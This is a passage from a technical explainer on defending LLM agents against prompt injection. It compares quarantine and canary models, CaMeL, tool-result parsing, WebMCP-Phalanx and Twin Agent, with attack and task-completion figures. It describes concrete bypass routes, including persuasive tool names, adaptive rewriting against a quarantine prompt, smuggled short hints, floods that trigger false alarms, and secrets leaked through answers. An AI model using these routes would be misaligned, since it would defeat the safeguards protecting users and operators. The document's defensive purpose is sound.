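The twenty answers are enough to single out one entry in a dictionary of a million words. They still don't form an instruction unless something decodes them into text, but they can convey a detailed and consistent lie, for example that the release changes only the documentation, adds no script and comes from the usual maintainer. A designer should therefore limit the number of questions as well as the options for each.

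Numeric fields also need limits. A 300-digit whole number can hold about 997 bits, or about 125 characters of text at eight bits each. The main agent is unlikely to decode such a number by accident, but there is no reason to allow one in a risk score field.

*L3M* states that its figure holds only if the timing and failures of a call reveal nothing beyond the word. If the subagent can also crash on purpose, the main agent sees four possible outcomes instead of three, which raises the figure to 2 bits. The figure measures only how many messages an attacker can choose from, not how much harm a message can do, since a single bit is enough to approve a malicious release.

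### The two-model pattern, step by step

A symbolic reference removes even this influence over what the main agent reads. It comes from Willison's 2023 proposal for a privileged model with tools and a quarantined model without them. A third component, the controller, is an ordinary program that runs the tools and carries data between the models. Willison's example is a user who asks for a summary of the latest email:

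1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email and assigns it to a variable, $VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name. The privileged model doesn't see the text.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
5. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. It tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
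6. The privileged model writes a reply that contains the name $VAR2, and the controller inserts the summary when it displays the reply to the user.

The same substitution works for actions. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a quarantined model finds an email address in an untrusted text. The privileged model calls the email tool with the variable's name as the recipient, and the program inserts the real address only when it makes the call.

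Willison warns developers not to relax this isolation by first passing the summary through other models, because their output must be isolated in the same way.

The user still reads the summary. Willison points out that an attacker could use the summary to persuade the user to copy private data into a malicious website, which separating the models does not prevent.

The pattern also prevents the main agent from making decisions that depend on the content. In the package update, the main agent could attach $VAR2 to a ticket for a human reviewer, but it couldn't use the summary to decide whether to approve the release. Jacob and colleagues make the same objection about bug fixing, where an agent that can't read the bug report has to guess what is wrong. Their typed fields let some information through.

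### What CaMeL adds

In the two-model pattern, an injection can't make the privileged model request a new action, but it can change a value in an action the user requested. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. If an attacker can write in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The privileged model can't detect the change because it receives only the variable's name.

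Google DeepMind's CaMeL system addresses this flaw. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks which values came from which others, and attaches tags, called capabilities, that record each value's source and who may read it.

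Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a security policy. An address extracted from an email counts as untrusted because the email is untrusted. The policy might require the user's approval before the assistant sends a message to anyone other than a trusted recipient, so CaMeL doesn't need to determine whether the address is really Bob's.

Such a rule would help less in package review, because any verdict on the release is based on a stranger's diff. Treating everything derived from that diff as untrusted would mean sending every approval to a person.

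CaMeL's quarantined model can be smaller than the privileged one and may run on the user's own computer, in which case the company that provides the privileged model never sees the user's emails. But somebody has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and users who receive too many approval requests may start accepting them without reading them.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) identifies a remaining danger in the two-model pattern. An injection can corrupt only the quarantined model's answer, but that answer may depend on anything in the query, including secrets. If the query contains a password and a later step sends the answer to an outsider, the password can leak without any unauthorised tool call. Each query should therefore contain only what the question requires.

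### Why a fixed answer can still be false

A wrong answer sometimes gains an attacker very little. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that searches a folder for invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can use a malicious file to trick the model into answering yes, so the agent emails that file, but the attacker could have achieved the same by putting a real invoice in the folder.

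In package review, a false answer from the canary may be all the attacker needs. "Adds install script: no" has the right type and breaks no rule, even when the package does add one. Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading inputs from the attacks their method is meant to prevent.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* measured the effect of fixed outputs on GPT-4o-mini, which had to classify security logs, summarise them and recommend a response. The average attack success rate across all tasks fell from 26.6% with a basic prompt to 11.8% when the researchers marked the log fields as untrusted data and restricted the output to fixed options. But with both defences in place, the most effective attack on the classification task still got 33% of malicious logs labelled benign, compared with 15% with the marking alone. A list of permitted answers can't correct a judgment that the attacker's text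 has already influenced. These figures cover one older model, with 120 malicious logs in each condition.

A designer can reduce the influence of a single false answer by combining several answers. In one of Jacob and colleagues' case studies, a shopping agent uses product reviews, any of which may contain an injection. The quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The main agent sees only the median scores and the number of reviews. One dishonest review among many can barely move a median, though an attacker who writes most of the reviews can set it. The package update has only one diff, so there are no separate inputs whose scores could be combined.

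### The same wrong word in a gate and in a reader

GitHub Next's detectors and *L3M*'s subagent both answer in one word, but a wrong answer can do more harm in GitHub Next's design. If its quorum wrongly clears the package update, the main agent reads the original diff, so the canaries' short answers no longer limit what the attacker can say to it. In *L3M*, a hijacked subagent can change only which of three words the main agent receives, so the likely result is one wrongly sorted bug report.

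*L3M* notes that the reader's advantage disappears if the main agent can also open the page. An operator who relies on a reader therefore has to block every other route the main agent has to the source, including web search, file access and links in earlier messages.

### Extracting only the data the task needs

A reader model can also restrict its output to the data the task needs. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* does this with a module called ParseData, which is separate from the CheckTool module that treats unexpected tool calls as alarms. When the agent decides to call a tool, a model specifies the data it expects, including the format and plausible values. Once the result arrives, the model extracts only that data for the agent. For example, an agent that needs a contact's email address doesn't receive the comments in the contact record, where an injection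 might be.

The table shows how *Tool Result Parsing* performed on the AgentDojo benchmark with ParseData alone.

| Model | Tasks completed without an attack: no defence | With ParseData | Successful attacks: no defence | With ParseData |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 55% | 10.6% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 38% | 14.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84% | 64% | 13.8% | 1.0% |

The attack rates here are averages over three kinds of attack. The published averages are a quarter lower because they also include the runs without an attack, where the rate is always zero.

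When the extracting model received the whole conversation instead of only the tool's result, Qwen's task completion rose from 64% to 72%, but Llama's fell from 38% to 26%. The researchers suggest that the extra text confuses weaker models.

ParseData still lets free text through whenever the task needs it. If the user wants a summary of an email, the necessary data is the body of the email, including any injection in it. CheckTool was added to handle this case, but it further reduces the number of completed tasks, as described earlier.

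ParseData's format rules are also applied by a model that has just read the attacker's text. An ordinary program could check that a date field contains a date or that an age falls between 0 and 120, and no injection could make it ignore the rule. Neither the model nor the program would catch a false value in the right format.

### WebMCP-Phalanx and the names of tools

WebMCP is a draft web standard that lets a page offer tools to a visiting agent, such as a function that adds an item to a shopping basket. Advertisers' scripts run on the same page as the site's own code and can also register tools. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence with two layers. In the first, the browser records which script owns each tool, so that no other script can replace or remove it. In the second, a quarantine agent that can't call tools reads each suspicious tool's description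 and output. It acts as a gate, passing the text to the privileged agent if it finds no injection.

| Where the attacker put the injection | No defence | Fixed rules remove the text | Quarantine agent reads the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | 69 of 80 attacks succeeded | 25 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Content returned by the tool | 42 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

The agents completed 56 of 80 tasks with the full defence while under attack through tool descriptions, and 61 of 80 when there was no attack. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the gate did not clearly reduce task completion in these tests.

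The attacker also writes the tool's name, which the privileged agent sees. In the two attacks that succeeded, the privileged agent called a malicious tool because of its name before the quarantine agent had inspected the content. In a separate experiment where fixed rules removed the malicious description, attacks never succeeded if the tool's name was unrelated to the task, but they succeeded 70% of the time if the name suggested an essential step.

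Lee and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew the quarantine agent's prompt and could see whether each attempt worked. This attacker got past the inspection of descriptions in 15 of 16 cases, typically after one revision. It did so by moving the persuasive part into the name, not because the quarantine agent misjudged the descriptions.

They recommend holding back every tool call until the quarantine agent has checked all the text the main agent can see, including names. A designer could go further and replace the names with neutral labels and a category from a fixed list. The same problem can arise wherever a system treats labels such as file names in a diff, email subject lines or GitHub issue titles as harmless metadata.

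### Content that provokes a false alarm

Some attackers want to stop work rather than take it over. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list denial of service among the aims of prompt injection, and a canary gives attackers a new way to do this. Someone who wants to delay a security fix could plant injection-like text in the material the canary reads, for example in a public comment attached to the release. Restricting the canary's output doesn't prevent this, because the attacker wants the canary to answer "harmful", which is one of the permitted words.

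Failing closed makes it easier for an attacker to get content blocked, since a malformed answer counts against the content just as a "harmful" verdict does. GitHub Next's quorum offers some protection, because two detectors have to answer "harmful" or fail before the gate blocks the item.

Attackers can also overload the people who review blocked items. In the earlier example with 100,000 items, the gate blocked about 1,115. If an attacker sent another 1,000 crude injections, the same detectors would catch about 986 of them, and the reviewers' queue would almost double.

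Even text that fails to produce the harmful action can interrupt the user's task. In a 20-run test by Lee and colleagues, a tool on one web page planted an instruction to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to another page. Removing the tool after the move reduced the attack's success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the text was still in the agent's conversation, and it lowered the share of completed tasks from 95% to 80%. In the runs where the task was not completed, the agent stopped to ask the user about the transfer the attacker had invented. When the system also marked the old text as no longer valid, no attack succeeded and the agent completed every task.

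An operator can limit the damage by blocking the smallest possible unit, such as one comment instead of the whole page. Separate review queues for different sources would also prevent a flood of items from one sender from delaying everyone else's.

### What restriction costs in completed tasks

In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise between free text and fixed answers. An Explore Agent reads the untrusted content and follows the progress of a Safe Agent, which has the tools. At each step, the Explore Agent may send a hint about what to do next, limited to 100 characters in the bug-fixing tests and 200 on AgentDojo. The researchers argue that attacks on the latest models usually need long texts, so a short hint leaves little room for one. A detector also checks every hint, and the Safe Agent is reminded not to treat hints as commands.

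| Test and model | Defence | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | None | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Two agents, no communication | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Hints of up to 100 characters | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hints of up to 200 characters | 62.9% | 0.1% |

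Complete separation made bug fixing impossible, because the agent with the tools never learned what the bug was. CaMeL halved the number of completed tasks on AgentDojo, although Hu and colleagues saved computing time by allowing it only three attempts at a plan instead of the usual ten. They put CaMeL's original result at about 35%, still far below the undefended agent's.

The hints don't seem to reduce average task completion, but completion on AgentDojo's Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, while it rose in the other three areas. The bug-fixing system also cost about twice as much to run as the original agent.

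A 100-character hint restricts the canary much less than a menu does. If each character can be any of the 95 printable ones on a standard keyboard, the hint can carry up to 657 bits, against 20 bits for twenty yes-or-no answers. In an adaptive test on 232 bug-fixing tasks, Hu and colleagues first searched for short malicious hints and then planted text in the bug reports to make the Explore Agent forward them. When they tested the forwarding step separately, the Explore Agent forwarded the hint every time. In the full test, malicious hints got past the detector at least once in 57 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of the 232 (4.7%).

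The researchers repeated those 11 tasks five times each, and no attack succeeded again. They attributed the original failures to randomness in the model's output, but an attacker who can submit many bug reports can keep trying until such a failure occurs. Hu and colleagues say their design offers no formal guarantee. A fixed menu does guarantee that no written instruction gets through, but it also leaves out every detail its designer didn't anticipate.

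### Rules for the software around the canary

A restricted format protects the checking agent only if ordinary code enforces it. The code should reject any answer that isn't on the list of permitted answers. It shouldn't search a longer reply for the word "harmless" or ask another model what the canary meant. If the canary also writes an explanation, the code should store it where no agent reads it, in line with GitHub Next's advice to ignore the detectors' reasoning.

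Alerts need the same restriction. If an alert quotes the flagged text and goes to a chat channel or ticket system that another agent monitors, the canary has passed the attack to that agent. An alert can instead contain an item number, the time and a reason from a fixed list, with the flagged text stored separately for a human investigator. Alerts should also leave out sender names and subject lines, since the attacker may have written them.

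The main agent's permissions should remain limited after a clean result, because in a gate the main agent then starts reading untrusted content, and the canary may have been wrong. Dongol studied agents that follow a plan made before they read any untrusted content. In his model, an agent is secure if an injection can't leak anything that the plan wouldn't have revealed anyway. He gave a software-checked proof that an agent meets this standard if, by the time it first reads untrusted content, the surrounding system has withdrawn every tool an injection could call and never restores any of them. The proof assumes that each injection triggers only one tool call and that the attacker can't learn anything from the timing of messages.

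A gate should remove an agent's tools before it hands over the content, because removing them later leaves a gap in which an injected call can succeed. However, an agent that has to answer an email after reading it then can't send the answer. Dongol also notes that a system that refuses every action would pass his test, so developers need to measure completed tasks separately.

A milder version is to choose the tools for each task in advance. In the *Tool Result Parsing* experiments, a model selected only the tools that the user's request required. This reduced the success rate of the strongest attack from 22–30% to 6–8%, depending on the model. When there was no attack, task completion rose from 62% to 65% for gpt-oss-120b, but fell from 49% to 44% for Llama and from 84% to 72% for Qwen.

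If a user approves actions individually, each approval should cover the exact content. In Dongol's example, a user approves an email reply, but the approval lets the agent send any one message. An injection makes the agent leak private data in a message first, which uses up the approval, so the system then blocks the user's own reply. If the approval covers only the exact reply, the system refuses the injected message unless it is identical to that reply.

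Under these rules, the main agent reads the package update's diff but cannot run code or publish anything. It returns "approve", "reject" or "ask a person" to an ordinary program. If the release adds an install script, the program sends the release to a person, even if the canary and the main agent have both cleared it.
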